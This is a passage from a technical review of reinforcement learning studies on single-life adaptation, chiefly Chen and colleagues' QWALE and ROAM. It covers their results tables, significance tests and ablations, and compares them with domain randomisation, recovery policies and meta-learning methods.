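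Each run had a limit of 200,000 steps. Chen and colleagues recorded failed runs at that limit, so the averages below reflect both how often a method failed and how long it took when it succeeded. Each cell gives the successes out of 10, followed in brackets by the average number of steps in thousands with its standard error.

| Method | Tabletop | Pointmass | HalfCheetah | Kitchen | Successes out of 40 |
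|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWALE | 9 (44.4 ± 24.6) | 8 (61.0 ± 28.8) | 10 (74.3 ± 9.5) | 8 (79.9 ± 21.7) | 35 |
| GAIL-s | 8 (83.2 ± 23.8) | 5 (100.9 ± 33.0) | 7 (99.2 ± 23.0) | 6 (111.3 ± 27.9) | 26 |
| GAIL-sa | 7 (61.5 ± 28.7) | 3 (140.4 ± 30.3) | 8 (102.0 ± 19.3) | 5 (127.8 ± 26.9) | 23 |
| SAC | 7 (123.7 ± 25.5) | 1 (198.1 ± 1.9) | 5 (128.9 ± 23.9) | 6 (112.5 ± 25.8) | 19 |
| SAC-RND | 7 (94.8 ± 26.9) | 1 (184.1 ± 15.9) | 3 (158.4 ± 20.5) | 4 (132.7 ± 26.2) | 15 |

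Behaviour cloning failed in every domain. SAC-RND had the fewest successes overall, so more exploration does not explain the advantage of the matching methods.

### A mug in a new place

When the mug was moved, each of the five methods succeeded in at least seven of its ten runs. QWALE succeeded nine times and SAC seven, but with so few runs that difference could easily be due to chance.

The methods differed much more in speed. The median run took 157,200 steps with SAC, 75,600 with GAIL-s, 8,900 with QWALE and 2,400 with GAIL-sa. Chen and colleagues write that QWALE had the lowest median in all four domains, but their table contradicts this for Tabletop.

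When GAIL-sa succeeded, it finished almost at once. Its ten runs used 615,000 steps in total, and the three failures account for 600,000 of them. The seven successes therefore took about 15,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 each, compared with an average of about 27,000 for QWALE's nine successes.

Its speed makes sense because moving the mug doesn't change the physics. Once the gripper holds the mug, the recorded actions are still correct, and a discriminator that takes actions as input can reward them directly.

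The novelty bonus may also have helped here. SAC-RND succeeded as often as SAC and needed about 29,000 fewer steps on average, but this difference is smaller than its standard error, so it may not be real. If it is real, one possible reason is that a gripper rewarded for reaching new places on a small table will probably bump into the mug before long.

### Wind

The largest difference in the study was in Pointmass. Fine-tuned SAC succeeded in one of ten runs, and its average implies that this took about 181,000 steps, close to the limit. SAC-RND also succeeded once, after about 41,000 steps. GAIL-s succeeded five times and QWALE eight times.

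GAIL-sa succeeded three times and GAIL-s five times, as one would expect if recorded actions mislead an agent in wind. In Tabletop, where the old actions still work, GAIL-sa had a much lower median than GAIL-s. These results fit the reasons for leaving actions out of the discriminator, though a difference of two successes is weak evidence.

The five successful GAIL-s runs averaged about 1,800 steps, while the other five had not succeeded after 200,000. QWALE's median was 1,700 steps. Its median and average together imply that six of its runs finished within about 3,400 steps and its other two successes took around 100,000 each.

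In the fast runs, the pretrained policy must already have resisted the wind to some extent, and learning then corrected a moderate drift. Agents collect experience for 1,000 steps before they begin to learn, which leaves 700 steps in a run that ends at step 1,700. Without any resistance, the wind would have carried the point to the top of the arena after about 235 steps. The point regains at most 0.2 units per step when it pushes down with full force, so in 700 steps it could have come down only 140 of the 200 units. Learning was still needed, since a pretrained policy that stopped learning at deployment never reached the goal in ten tries.

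GAIL-s agents that failed to get back within the first few thousand steps did not recover in another 190,000. This would be expected if the bonus flattens out far from the recorded states, as it does with an ideal discriminator. QWALE's two late successes are the only sign in this domain that matching can bring an agent back after a very long time off course, and two runs is a small sample. Those successes also depended on the point being able to push slightly harder than the wind, which keeps the old line within reach.

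### Hurdles

QWALE completed all ten HalfCheetah runs, GAIL-sa eight, GAIL-s seven, SAC five and SAC-RND three. (Chen and colleagues say in their conclusion that no algorithm reached 100% success, which must mean across all the domains together.)

Matching can help even though the task reward already favours forward movement, because that reward also penalises effort. A cheetah stuck against a hurdle gains no distance whatever it tries, so its immediate reward is highest if it stops moving its joints. To escape, it may have to back up or right itself, both of which lower its reward at first. A bonus for resembling recorded states rewards a fallen cheetah for getting back into a running posture before it has covered any new ground.

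In videos on Chen and colleagues' project page, the fine-tuned agent gets stuck at the hurdles, while the QWALE agent recovers and continues towards the goal.

The bonus for familiarity probably also made up more of the reward than distance did. QWALE covered 300 units in 74,300 steps on average, or 0.004 units per step, while the bonus adds 0.69 per step at equal densities and a weight of 1.

SAC's five successful runs averaged about 58,000 steps, fewer than the 74,300 averaged by the ten QWALE runs. This comparison is unfair to QWALE because SAC's average leaves out the harder runs, which it failed. Still, it suggests that QWALE's gain in HalfCheetah came from freeing agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck, rather than from speeding up runs that were going well.

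### Two doors instead of one

In Kitchen, plain matching did not visibly improve on SAC. GAIL-s and SAC each succeeded six times, with averages of 111,300 and 112,500 steps and medians of 122,100 and 122,300. GAIL-sa did slightly worse, with five successes. Only QWALE did better than SAC, with eight successes and a median of 59,300 steps.

Matching may have helped less here because the task reward already measures how far each door has to go, and closing one door leads to a situation the agent has practised. For example, if the arm closes the microwave first, the cabinet is open and the microwave shut, the same state in which the recorded cabinet runs began.

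Plain matching could also work against the agent at that point. Much of the prior data consists of states with one door open, so an agent in such a state already earns a bonus for familiarity. QWALE gives more weight to states in which the task is nearly complete, which could lead the arm to go on to the second door. That would explain why only the weighted method beat SAC, but the difference between eight successes and six is small and may be due to chance.

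### Where the agents went

To see how the agents recovered, Chen and colleagues plotted the path of the mug in Tabletop and of the point in Pointmass during one trial each with SAC and QWALE. The SAC agent drifts away from the states in expert runs and stays away, while the QWALE agent returns to them and follows them to the goal. In a second set of plots, they coloured the QWALE paths by the discriminator's reward, which rises as the agent nears the goal.

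These plots match the proposed mechanism and make it easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it. SAC solved Tabletop in seven of ten runs, so a trial in which it never recovers is not typical of that domain. Chen and colleagues point out that the colours show reward rising with time, but this would happen in almost any successful trial, because the trial ends at the goal and the weighting gives goal states a high reward. A better test would count how often agents return to recorded states before they succeed, across all runs and methods. SAC's successes would be especially informative, because they would show whether agents can recover just as well without returning to those states.

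### Expert demonstrations in place of mixed data

Chen and colleagues also tried the three matching methods with expert demonstrations as prior data, ten for Tabletop and three for Pointmass. This time the agents started the trial with untrained policies and value functions. QWALE still used the Q-function from the earlier practice runs to weight the demonstrations, so it had information that the two versions of GAIL lacked.

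Both versions of GAIL now solved Tabletop consistently. In Pointmass, GAIL-sa did especially badly, as it had with the mixed data. QWALE matched or beat both on every measure.

The demonstrations helped the GAIL agents, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the better data. But the agents also no longer carried over behaviour from a policy trained for the old environment, and they had far fewer old transitions to learn from. A Pointmass demonstration needs at least 98 steps, so three demonstrations come to about 300 transitions if the expert goes nearly straight, compared with 50,000 in the main experiments. After 1,000 steps in the wind, new transitions would outnumber old ones by about three to one, whereas in the main experiments old ones still outnumbered new ones by fifty to one at that point. An agent that learns mostly from the current environment might do better regardless of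 the quality of its old data.

This experiment shows that matching can work without a pretrained policy, which matters for a robot that has a few recordings of a task but has never trained on it. The experiment had no purely reward-driven agent, so it cannot show whether matching works better than maximising reward.

### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a method's success rate. If a method succeeds in eight of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. Chen, Sharma and colleagues warn in the notes to their code for *Single-Life Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that results can vary a great deal between runs and that evaluating a method often takes many runs.

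Fisher's exact test is suitable for counts this small. It gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if both methods really had the same chance of success. Applied to the successes in the main table, the two-sided test gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Tabletop | Pointmass | HalfCheetah | Kitchen | All 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWALE and SAC | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.0003 |
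| QWALE and GAIL-s | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| GAIL-s and SAC | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The evidence that QWALE beats fine-tuned SAC is good, and it doesn't depend only on the wind test, Pointmass. Without Pointmass, QWALE has 27 successes out of 30 and SAC has 18, which gives a p-value of about 0.015. Within single domains, only the wind result is really convincing. With four comparisons, a cautious reader would want each p-value to be below 0.0125, and HalfCheetah's is not.

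The comparison between GAIL-s and SAC gives the most direct evidence on whether familiar states help in themselves, because the two methods differ mainly in the bonus for familiarity. GAIL-s succeeded 26 times and SAC 19 times, a gap that would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Without Pointmass, the gap shrinks to 21 against 18.

Plain matching does better when measured by step counts. In the wind, GAIL-s needed 97,200 fewer steps than SAC on average, which is 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. That is a substantial effect, though standard errors are a rough guide when so many runs stop at the limit. In the other domains the lead was 1.2, 0.9 and 0.03 standard errors, so the evidence for plain matching comes largely from the wind domain.

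QWALE leads GAIL-s in every domain, but only by about one standard error, which is too small to mean much in any single domain. Pooled over all 40 runs, the lead has a p-value of 0.03. Value weighting probably helps, but the experiments are too small to show how much or in which kinds of situation. If the true success rates in the wind were 80% and 50%, it would take roughly 40 runs per method to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

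The pooled figures cover only the four domains that Chen and colleagues assembled for these tests, and the result might be reversed in a fifth. The runs may also be less independent than they look. The published code includes prior data and pretrained models for Pointmass and HalfCheetah. If all ten runs in a domain started from one pretrained model, the differences between them reflect chance during deployment but not during practice. An unusually poor policy from practice would then handicap every SAC run.

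In wind, an SAC agent that started with no pretraining also succeeded eight times out of ten. The test therefore shows that QWALE and fine-tuned SAC differ in wind, but it does not show that fine-tuned SAC failed because its learning was driven by reward.

### The claim in the abstract

According to the abstract, methods based on distribution matching were "20-60% more successful". No obvious reading of the table gives exactly this range. The closest is QWALE's relative increase in successes over the next-best method, which is 13% in Tabletop, 60% in Pointmass, 25% in HalfCheetah and 33% in Kitchen. In the same order, the gains over SAC are 20, 70, 50 and 20 percentage points for QWALE, and 10, 40, 20 and 0 points for plain matching on states.

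Chen and colleagues gave the same range in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, so the figure may have come from earlier runs. The table better supports their claim that QWALE took 20–40% fewer steps on average than the next-best method, since it shows reductions of 25% to 40%.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of QWALE or results on the same four domains. Two papers by other researchers mention the single-life setting as related to their own, but neither tests whether returning to recorded states helps. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) compares the setting to learning in one continuous deployment, which it demonstrates with a simulated swimmer. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) cites it among approaches to learning a task in one attempt.

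*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023), by four of the same researchers and new co-authors, is the nearest thing to a follow-up. They placed a four-legged robot in the single-life setting and let it switch between several pretrained ways of walking. They did not compare it with QWALE, so the work is not a replication, but they did compare it with an agent that fine-tuned one policy on all the old data. In simulation, with a limit of 10,000 steps, the fine-tuning agent averaged 8,089 steps when the friction under its feet kept changing and 3,797 when its joints froze one after another. The switching agent averaged 1,018 and 1,199. Fine-tuning was again slow to adapt within a single life, on different tasks, but the faster method chose among behaviours the robot already had, with no bonus for returning to recorded states.

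## Is reward maximisation at fault, or the way the agents were prepared?

Chen and colleagues blame the value function that a fine-tuned agent learned in the source environment, because its estimates are unreliable in states that the prior data do not cover. Overestimates draw the policy towards such states, and it may leave states that would have led to the goal. If the reward is sparse, the agent receives none in either set of states and may wander for the rest of its life.

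This explanation attributes the agents' trouble to their preparation. An agent with an accurate value function, or with no earlier value function, could pursue the same reward without the same trouble.

### How an overestimate misleads an agent

A value function's estimates can be too high or too low, but the policy favours states whose estimates are too high. If ten neighbouring unfamiliar states all have a true value of 0.1 and the estimates are wrong by up to 0.2 either way, the policy will move towards a state whose estimate is close to 0.3.

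Experience should correct the error slowly, as the agent reaches unfamiliar states and earns nothing. The target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which is probably unfamiliar too. If the estimates are 0.5 throughout a region, the new target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so a full round of updates removes 1% of the error. Chen and colleagues reduce bootstrapping, so a round removes about 2% and the estimates halve in about 34 rounds.

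The agent also samples its new experience rarely. With 256 transitions in a batch and about 51,000 in the store, any one transition is sampled about once in 200 updates. At that rate, 34 rounds take roughly 7,000 updates, even if every update hits its target exactly. Meanwhile, the agent has moved on to other states, which also have errors.

Once the value estimates around the agent have fallen to nearly zero, they no longer mislead it, but they are also too similar to guide it.

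In principle, a fine-tuned agent still has what it needs to find its way back. The recorded transitions, including the successes, stay in its store, so the values along the old route stay high. If its critic extrapolated well, the values would rise towards that route from any direction. QWALE's discriminator also depends on how a small network extrapolates, but it trains at every step on the agent's recent states, labelled as unlike the recorded ones. The critic learns about those recent states only from a reward of zero and its own estimates for neighbouring states.

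Chen and colleagues did not measure any overestimates. They rely on the plotted path of one SAC agent in each of two domains and on earlier work about how value functions err outside their training data. Overestimates would be easy to check for in the two domains with sparse rewards. A run that never reaches the goal has a true return of zero, so any positive estimate along its path was too high (leaving aside SAC's bonus for varied actions). Without that check, other explanations remain possible. The pretrained policy may vary its actions too little to find anything new, or the agent may learn too much from transitions that reflect the old physics.

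### Three more versions of SAC

The appendix to the study helps to separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues ran three further versions of SAC, ten times each in all four domains:

- SAC-scratch starts with untrained networks and learns only during its single life.
- SAC-no online keeps the pretrained policy and never updates it.
- SAC-BC fine-tunes as usual, with an added behaviour-cloning loss on the prior data.

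Each cell below gives the successes out of 10, followed in brackets by the average number of steps in thousands with its standard error.

| Version | Tabletop | Pointmass | HalfCheetah | Kitchen | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-scratch | 8 (99.5 ± 22.5) | 8 (120.8 ± 18.5) | 0 (200.0 ± 0) | 3 (155.0 ± 24.5) | 19 |
| SAC-no online | 2 (181.5 ± 17.9) | 0 (200.0 ± 0) | 3 (143.7 ± 28.6) | 0 (200.0 ± 0) | 5 |
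| SAC-BC | 6 (80.8 ± 32.5) | 0 (200.0 ± 0) | 7 (93.5 ± 23.6) | 6 (101.1 ± 28.1) | 19 |

Ordinary fine-tuned SAC also succeeded 19 times, so pretraining made no difference to the overall count, but it made a large difference within the domains. In the wind, the agent with no pretraining succeeded eight times and the pretrained one once, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in 200. The eight successes took about 101,000 steps each, less than a third of the 350,000 practice steps that the failed agents had been given.

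QWALE also succeeded eight times in the wind. It was faster, averaging 61,000 steps against 121,000, though the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. So an agent that maximises reward without trying to match past behaviour can finish this task about as often as QWALE.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how eight of the ten untrained agents reached the target, and it is hard to see how they did. Random actions roughly cancel out, so the wind should have carried an untrained agent to the top left-hand corner of the arena by the time it starts to learn, after 1,000 steps. From there it must push downwards at close to full force for at least 1,000 steps, without any reward, and hit a target with a radius of 2 units in an arena of 200 by 400. The experiment ought to be repeated because so much depends on its result.

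Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining can be counterproductive when the shift is large. Oddly, they illustrate this with Tabletop, where SAC-scratch had eight successes and fine-tuned SAC had seven, which is no real difference. The wind is a much better example.

Pretraining probably helped in the other two domains. Fine-tuned SAC succeeded five times in HalfCheetah, compared with none for SAC-scratch, and six times in Kitchen, compared with three. This pattern fits the explanation based on overestimated values, which predicts the most harm where the reward is sparse. But HalfCheetah and Kitchen also require the most difficult movements, and 200,000 steps may be too few to learn them from scratch.

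QWALE started from the same pretrained networks as fine-tuned SAC and succeeded at least eight times in every domain, which neither of the reward-only agents did. Picking the better of those two in each domain, with hindsight, gives reward maximisation 8, 8, 5 and 6 successes, or 27 in all. QWALE still has more, with 35, but the two-sided p-value of the gap rises to 0.06, and plain matching on states has only 26. QWALE's benefit therefore seems to come largely from letting an agent keep what it learned during practice and still recover when some of it is wrong.

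The two remaining versions show how much the agents gain from learning during the trial and what kind of familiarity helps. With a frozen policy, the agents succeeded only 5 times. The two successes in Tabletop took more than 100,000 steps on average, so the gripper probably reached the mug by chance.

SAC-BC never succeeded in the wind, where the recorded actions are wrong. In Tabletop, where they are right, its six successes took about 1,300 steps each, faster than those of any other method, while the other four runs never finished. Outside the wind it succeeded 19 times out of 30, compared with 18 for fine-tuned SAC and 27 for QWALE. The cloning loss therefore made some runs quicker without rescuing many that would have failed. Like plain behaviour cloning, the loss applies only in recorded states. (Chen and colleagues write that QWALE significantly outperforms all three versions on average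 steps. Its averages are the lowest in every domain, but outside the wind its lead over SAC-BC is less than one standard error.)

They also tried Progressive Networks, a method from continual learning, in Tabletop only. It freezes the pretrained network so that new learning can't overwrite old skills, and trains a new network beside it that can use the old one's internal features. It succeeded three times out of ten and averaged 159,000 steps, worse than both ordinary fine-tuning and starting from scratch, so overwriting was probably not what held the fine-tuned agents back.

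### Which part of the preparation does the damage?

Unlike fine-tuned SAC, SAC-scratch starts with an untrained policy and an untrained critic, and its replay buffer presumably holds no old transitions. Any of these differences could explain its success in the wind.

Other results from the same study rule out some simple answers. Too little exploration cannot easily be the whole problem, because SAC-RND earned a bonus for novelty and still succeeded only once in the wind. Old transitions cannot be fatal on their own, because QWALE learned from the same 50,000. To go further, one would need runs that Chen and colleagues do not report:

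- **A pretrained policy with an untrained critic.** If overestimated values do the damage, this agent should do well in the wind.
- **Pretrained networks with few or no old transitions.** This would show how much harm the outdated physics does.
- **A pessimistic critic.** Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, have ways of holding down estimates that the data do not support. An agent with such a critic would maximise the same reward with fewer overestimates.
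- **Untrained networks with the same prior data, with and without the matching bonus.** This would show whether matching helps an agent that has no bad pretraining to overcome. The experiment with expert demonstrations came close, but it had no reward-only agent.

### Practising in more than one environment

All the pretrained agents in the study practised on a narrow set of conditions, and none of them practised in wind or among hurdles. Roboticists often prepare agents differently. In domain randomisation, they vary the dynamics during training, for instance by giving the point a different wind in every practice run. The agent then maximises its average reward over all these environments:

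maximise E_μ [ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ],

where μ stands for the randomly chosen conditions of a run. The objective still has no term for familiarity, but the training experience is much broader. An agent that had practised in winds of many strengths would probably find one more wind quite ordinary. The drawback is that a single policy has to suit every condition, and it may not be very good in any of them.

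Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method from 2021, lets a robot's policy adjust to conditions such as a slippery floor without any reward or further training once deployed. A base policy first learns in simulation with access to a description of the environment, such as the friction of the ground. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, where the description isn't available, the policy uses the estimate instead.

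Both methods require designers to guess in advance what might change. Chen and colleagues' *Adapt On-the-Go* (revised 2025) instead lets a walking robot switch between separate behaviours at every step.

### ROAM

Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM) starts with behaviours that an agent has already learned by reinforcement learning in different environments. One might be walking normally, and another limping with a frozen knee. Each behaviour has its own policy, value function and records. If the agent always used the behaviour with the highest value in its current state, an overestimate would make it choose a behaviour that was never trained in that situation.

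ROAM therefore trains the value functions further before deployment, using the loss

L = (1 − β) L_Bellman + β L_CE.

L_Bellman is the usual loss, which makes each estimate agree with the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. L_CE is a cross-entropy term. For a state s from the records of behaviour j, it is

−log [ exp V_j(s) / Σ_k exp V_k(s) ],

where the sum runs over all behaviours. It treats the values as scores in a classifier that has to identify which behaviour visited the state.

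For example, a state from the records of normal walking might have a value of 2 for walking and 3 for limping. The classifier then assigns walking a probability of 0.27, so training raises the value for walking and lowers the value for limping, each with a slope of 0.73. If the values were 4 and 2 instead, walking would have a probability of 0.88 and the slope would be only 0.12, so training would change the values much less.

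During deployment, the robot picks behaviour i with probability proportional to exp V_i(s), takes one action and chooses again. It can also fine-tune the chosen behaviour as it goes. This fine-tuning uses copies of the original value functions, so the cross-entropy term affects only which behaviour the robot picks.

Chen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If state s is unfamiliar to behaviour i and familiar to behaviour j, then for a large enough β below 1 the trained values satisfy V_i(s) ≤ V_j(s). The proof finds where the slope of the loss is zero. At such a point, V_i(s) equals its usual Bellman target plus a positive multiple of

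β/(1 − β) × [ 1 − Σ_k (p_k(s)/p_i(s)) q_i(s) ],

where p_k(s) is how often behaviour k visits s and q_i(s) is the classifier's probability for behaviour i. Suppose there are two behaviours, the classifier assigns each a probability of 0.5, and j visits the state 20 times as often as i. The bracket is then 1 − 21 × 0.5 = −9.5 for i and 1 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.475 for j. The factor β/(1 − β) is 1 when β is 0.5 and 9 when β is 0.9, so a large enough β can outweigh any limited difference between the Bellman targets.

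The result assumes a separate value for every state and no errors from sampling or approximation. It also applies only where at least one behaviour is familiar with the state, so it doesn't rank behaviours in states that are new to all of them. Familiarity can also favour the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROAM may fail when the worse behaviour is more familiar with the state and also starts with the higher estimate. If the worse behaviour is more familiar but the original estimates rank the two correctly, β must not be too large, yet the same β must be large enough for the theorem to hold.

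### ROAM in simulation

The simulated robot was a Unitree Go1, which has four legs and had to walk 10 metres within 10,000 steps. In the frozen-joint test, it had nine behaviours, each trained with a different joint frozen. During the trial, one of the three remaining joints was frozen, and which one changed every 100 steps. In the friction test, it had four behaviours, each trained with one slippery foot. Every 50 steps, the friction under one or two feet changed to levels lower than any in training.

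The main competing method was RLPD, a version of SAC that draws half of each batch from old data and half from new. Here it fine-tuned a single policy on the records of all the behaviours. The averages below come from the paper's table on the effect of fine-tuning during deployment.

| Method | Steps, changing friction | Steps, frozen joints |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 8,089 ± 868 | 3,797 ± 1,029 |
| ROAM, selection only | 1,268 ± 334 | 1,565 ± 339 |
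| ROAM | 1,018 ± 225 | 1,199 ± 439 |

The robot in the middle row learned nothing during the trial and only switched between fixed policies, yet it achieved 96% of ROAM's saving over RLPD in the friction test and 86% in the frozen-joint test. Most of the saving therefore came from good preparation.

RLPD's slowness makes it unlikely that the excess of old data was the only problem with fine-tuning in the QWALE experiments. Fine-tuned agents there had too few new transitions in each batch, and RLPD was slow even though it corrects that shortage.

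RMA struggled in both tests as well, although it had unlimited practice in the prior environments. (Chen and colleagues write that RLPD and RMA did better with changing friction than with frozen joints. For RLPD this is the reverse of the figures above, so either the text or the table is wrong.)

A separate table, on sensitivity to β, shows how much the familiarity term matters. In the friction test, ROAM needed 7,610 steps with β at 0.01, nearly as many as RLPD, but 2,082 at 0.1, 772 at 0.5 and 1,466 at 0.9. With frozen joints, it needed 2,698, 1,331, 628 and 735 steps at the same four values of β. The main runs also used a β of 0.5, so the difference between their averages and the 0.5 figures here gives an idea of how much results vary between sets of runs.

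The ROAM study, unlike the QWALE study, measured values in unfamiliar states. With frozen joints, a behaviour's value function barely distinguished states in its own records from states in other behaviours' records before the extra training, averaging 779 and 746. After the training, the averages were 779 and 543. With changing friction, the average in unfamiliar states fell much less, from 1,218 to 1,193. But the robot chooses according to exponentials of these values, so a lead of 5 points makes one behaviour about 148 times as likely as another, and even a small correction can change the choice.

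These measurements don't prove that the original values were too high, because the true values are unknown. But lowering the original values in unfamiliar states made the robot much faster, which supports the overestimation account better than the QWALE study does.

The term does not make the robot choose whatever is most familiar. Chen and colleagues cut one behaviour's records from 40,000 transitions to 5,000, then tested the robot in conditions that suited that behaviour. The robot still chose it 53% of the time, down from 78% before the cut. The average time rose only from 574 to 591 steps.

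### ROAM on a real robot

On a physical Go1, the behaviours were normal walking and four ways of walking with a frozen joint, one for each leg. The robot then had to drag a 6.2 kg box with one back leg, drag a load that varied between about 2.4 and 4.2 kg, and walk with roller skates on its front feet. Chen and colleagues ran three trials of each method on each task. The table gives the average time and average number of falls or readjustments.

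| Method | Heavy box | Changing load | Roller skates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 32.0 s, 1.0 falls | Did not finish |
| Classifier chooses the behaviour | 42.7 s, 3.0 falls | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls |
| ROAM | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls | 27.3 s, 1.0 falls |

None of the behaviours came from practice with boxes or skates. When the robot dragged a box, ROAM often chose the behaviour for a frozen joint on the loaded leg, which let the other three legs do the pulling.

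These averages are rough because each cell has three trials, and neither RLPD nor RMA was included. Counting readjustments is also hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody helps the robot. But the roller-skate result is large, and shows that a robot can sometimes handle a quite new situation by reusing a skill it learned for a different one.

ROAM has elements of both reward maximisation and matching. Its behaviours come from maximising reward, and it has no bonus for returning to recorded states. But its cross-entropy term closely resembles QWALE's discriminator, since both use classifiers to judge how well the current state fits past data. QWALE uses this judgement to draw the agent back to familiar states, while ROAM uses it to choose a behaviour whose past data fits the robot's current state. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear which works better.

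### One attempt without preparation

The success of SAC-scratch in the wind suggests that an agent might sometimes manage with no preparation. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* makes a theoretical case for this. A robot's body moves continuously, so each experience closely resembles the one before, and a long run can contain much less information than its length suggests. To counter this, the method favours paths that spread widely through the state space as well as earning task reward. The paper proves that, under the method's assumptions, an agent can learn within one continuous attempt.

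SAC encourages varied actions, but these don't necessarily lead to varied states. In the wind, random pushes in all directions would leave the point in a corner. An agent that aimed for varied paths would have a reason to work its way back down, even before it had received any reward.

The proof assumes that the agent can move throughout its state space, much as the single-life setting assumes that no mistake is permanent. The method also addresses a different problem, because its agent has no earlier training to unlearn.

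### Practising recovery itself

Chen and colleagues partly blamed poor recovery on resets, which spare agents from having to practise it. Resets that put the agent in trouble can instead make it practise recovering. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained recovery policies this way for three simulated robots, a HalfCheetah, a four-legged Ant and a Go1. Each policy learned with SAC, without demonstrations or reward for the main task. It started each run in a heavily randomised state and was rewarded for standing up and staying stable.

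During later training on the main task, the recovery policy takes control whenever the robot's height and tilt stray too far from an upright pose, and hands back control once the robot is stable. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the policy from states where the main policy had got into difficulty. In one representative run for each robot, it brought the robot back 97% to 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and Go1 and 70% to 91% on Ant. Ant's recovery policy is weaker partly because a heavy penalty on forceful movements limits how strongly it can correct.

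Reward alone can therefore produce an agent that recovers reliably, provided it has practised from bad states. However, this reward already tells the robot to return to an upright pose, which a designer chose by hand. QWALE uses recorded states for the same purpose. Specifying the target by hand is easy for a walking robot, but it would be much harder for a kitchen robot with dozens of objects that might be out of place.

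The main policy can learn from these interventions too. Daneshmand and colleagues trained it to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. When evaluated afterwards with recovery switched off, their Ant earned an average reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and no recovery policy earned 299 and fell 939 times. The full method reached the target reward on Ant in all ten runs, while versions that didn't require recoveries to succeed reached it in at most two out of ten. QWALE's weights are similarly selective, favouring the better part of its records.

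During this preparation, a recovery policy falls many times as it learns. Excluding those falls, the full method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1. Counting them all towards a single training run reduces these factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On a two-legged walker, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the robot from learning its task.

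These experiments measure falls during simulated training, in the environments where the recovery policies learned. They don't show how well such a policy works in wind or with a damaged leg.

### Learning how to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning prepares an agent for change more directly. The agent trains on many tasks, and its reward depends on how well it does while it is still working out which task it faces. This way, it can learn how to explore and how to use what it finds.

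In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a small neural network as its memory. The agent updates this network at every step, including after deployment, by training it to predict one representation of its latest experience from another. The rest of the agent stays fixed at test time. Because the agent does not fine-tune a value function during the test, the error that Chen and colleagues blame for drifting cannot arise in the same way.

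METTA's results in a maze are the most relevant, because the only reward there is 1 for reaching the goal. METTA took an average of 195 steps per episode, out of a maximum of 500, and visited 45% of the maze. Two transformer-based methods took 373 and 427 steps and visited 33% and 25%. METTA had learned to search without any reward to follow, which a fine-tuned SAC agent never had reason to practise. When Najar and colleagues turned off the updates to METTA's memory, its success with new start and goal positions in the maze fell sharply.

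METTA also succeeded more than half the time on types of robot manipulation that were not in its training. But in these tests the environment resets between episodes, and the agent gets between 10 and 25 episodes on the same task. It can therefore learn from earlier failures, which is an important advantage over an agent with a single life.

The first episode of each test is closer to the single-life setting. In a task where a robot arm must push an object to a hidden goal, the agent that updated its memory did much better in the first episode than the one that did not. The updating agent had no earlier episodes to draw on, so the benefit came from adapting within that episode. But each episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the agent does not have to undo the results of a long series of mistakes.

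### Which reward-driven agents does the finding cover?

Chen and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning covers agents that practised in one source environment, with resets that returned them to ordinary starting states, and then carried their policy, value function and old data into a changed environment. The finding is useful because many real agents are prepared this way. But it concerns this method of preparation, and the evidence does not cover agents that have practised under varied conditions, trained from bad starting states or learned how to search.

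Better preparation might also help matching past behaviour. If the point had practised in many winds, its records would include states far from the direct line and successful routes back. The slope in the discriminator's output would then begin much further from that line, and QWALE might improve as much as competing methods. Nobody has yet given both kinds of agent the same varied practice and compared them in a single life.

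## When does returning to familiar states lead an agent astray?

Varied practice would give an agent more familiar states to return to, but returning to them helps only if good behaviour in the changed environment visits much the same states as good behaviour did before. Chen and colleagues rely on this premise without stating it. If it holds, the recorded states mark a route to the goal; otherwise, the agent can earn a bonus for going the wrong way.

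Returning to familiar states can work even when past data doesn't cover the whole route. A cheetah has to leap over a hurdle in ways that running on flat ground never requires, so some of its best states are probably missing from the data. QWALE still finished all ten hurdle runs, perhaps because most of the course required ordinary running.

### When do the old and new routes coincide?

In *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to balance a pendulum under a gravity of 5 and another under a gravity of 10. Both policies kept the pendulum in the same good states, near upright and moving slowly, but used different torques to do so.

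They also prove that the best policies in two environments have exactly the same state distribution if three conditions hold:

- If the agent can get from one state to another in a single step in one environment, it can also do so in the other.
- The same action in the same state leads to next states less than ε_m apart.
- The action gap Δ is greater than (2 − γ)λ₁λ₂ε_m/(1 − γ).

The action gap is the smallest loss an agent can incur, in any state, by taking an action other than the best one. λ₁ limits how sharply the reward changes with the action, and λ₂ limits how much the action must change to shift the next state by one unit. When γ is 0.99, the gap must exceed 101 times λ₁λ₂ε_m.

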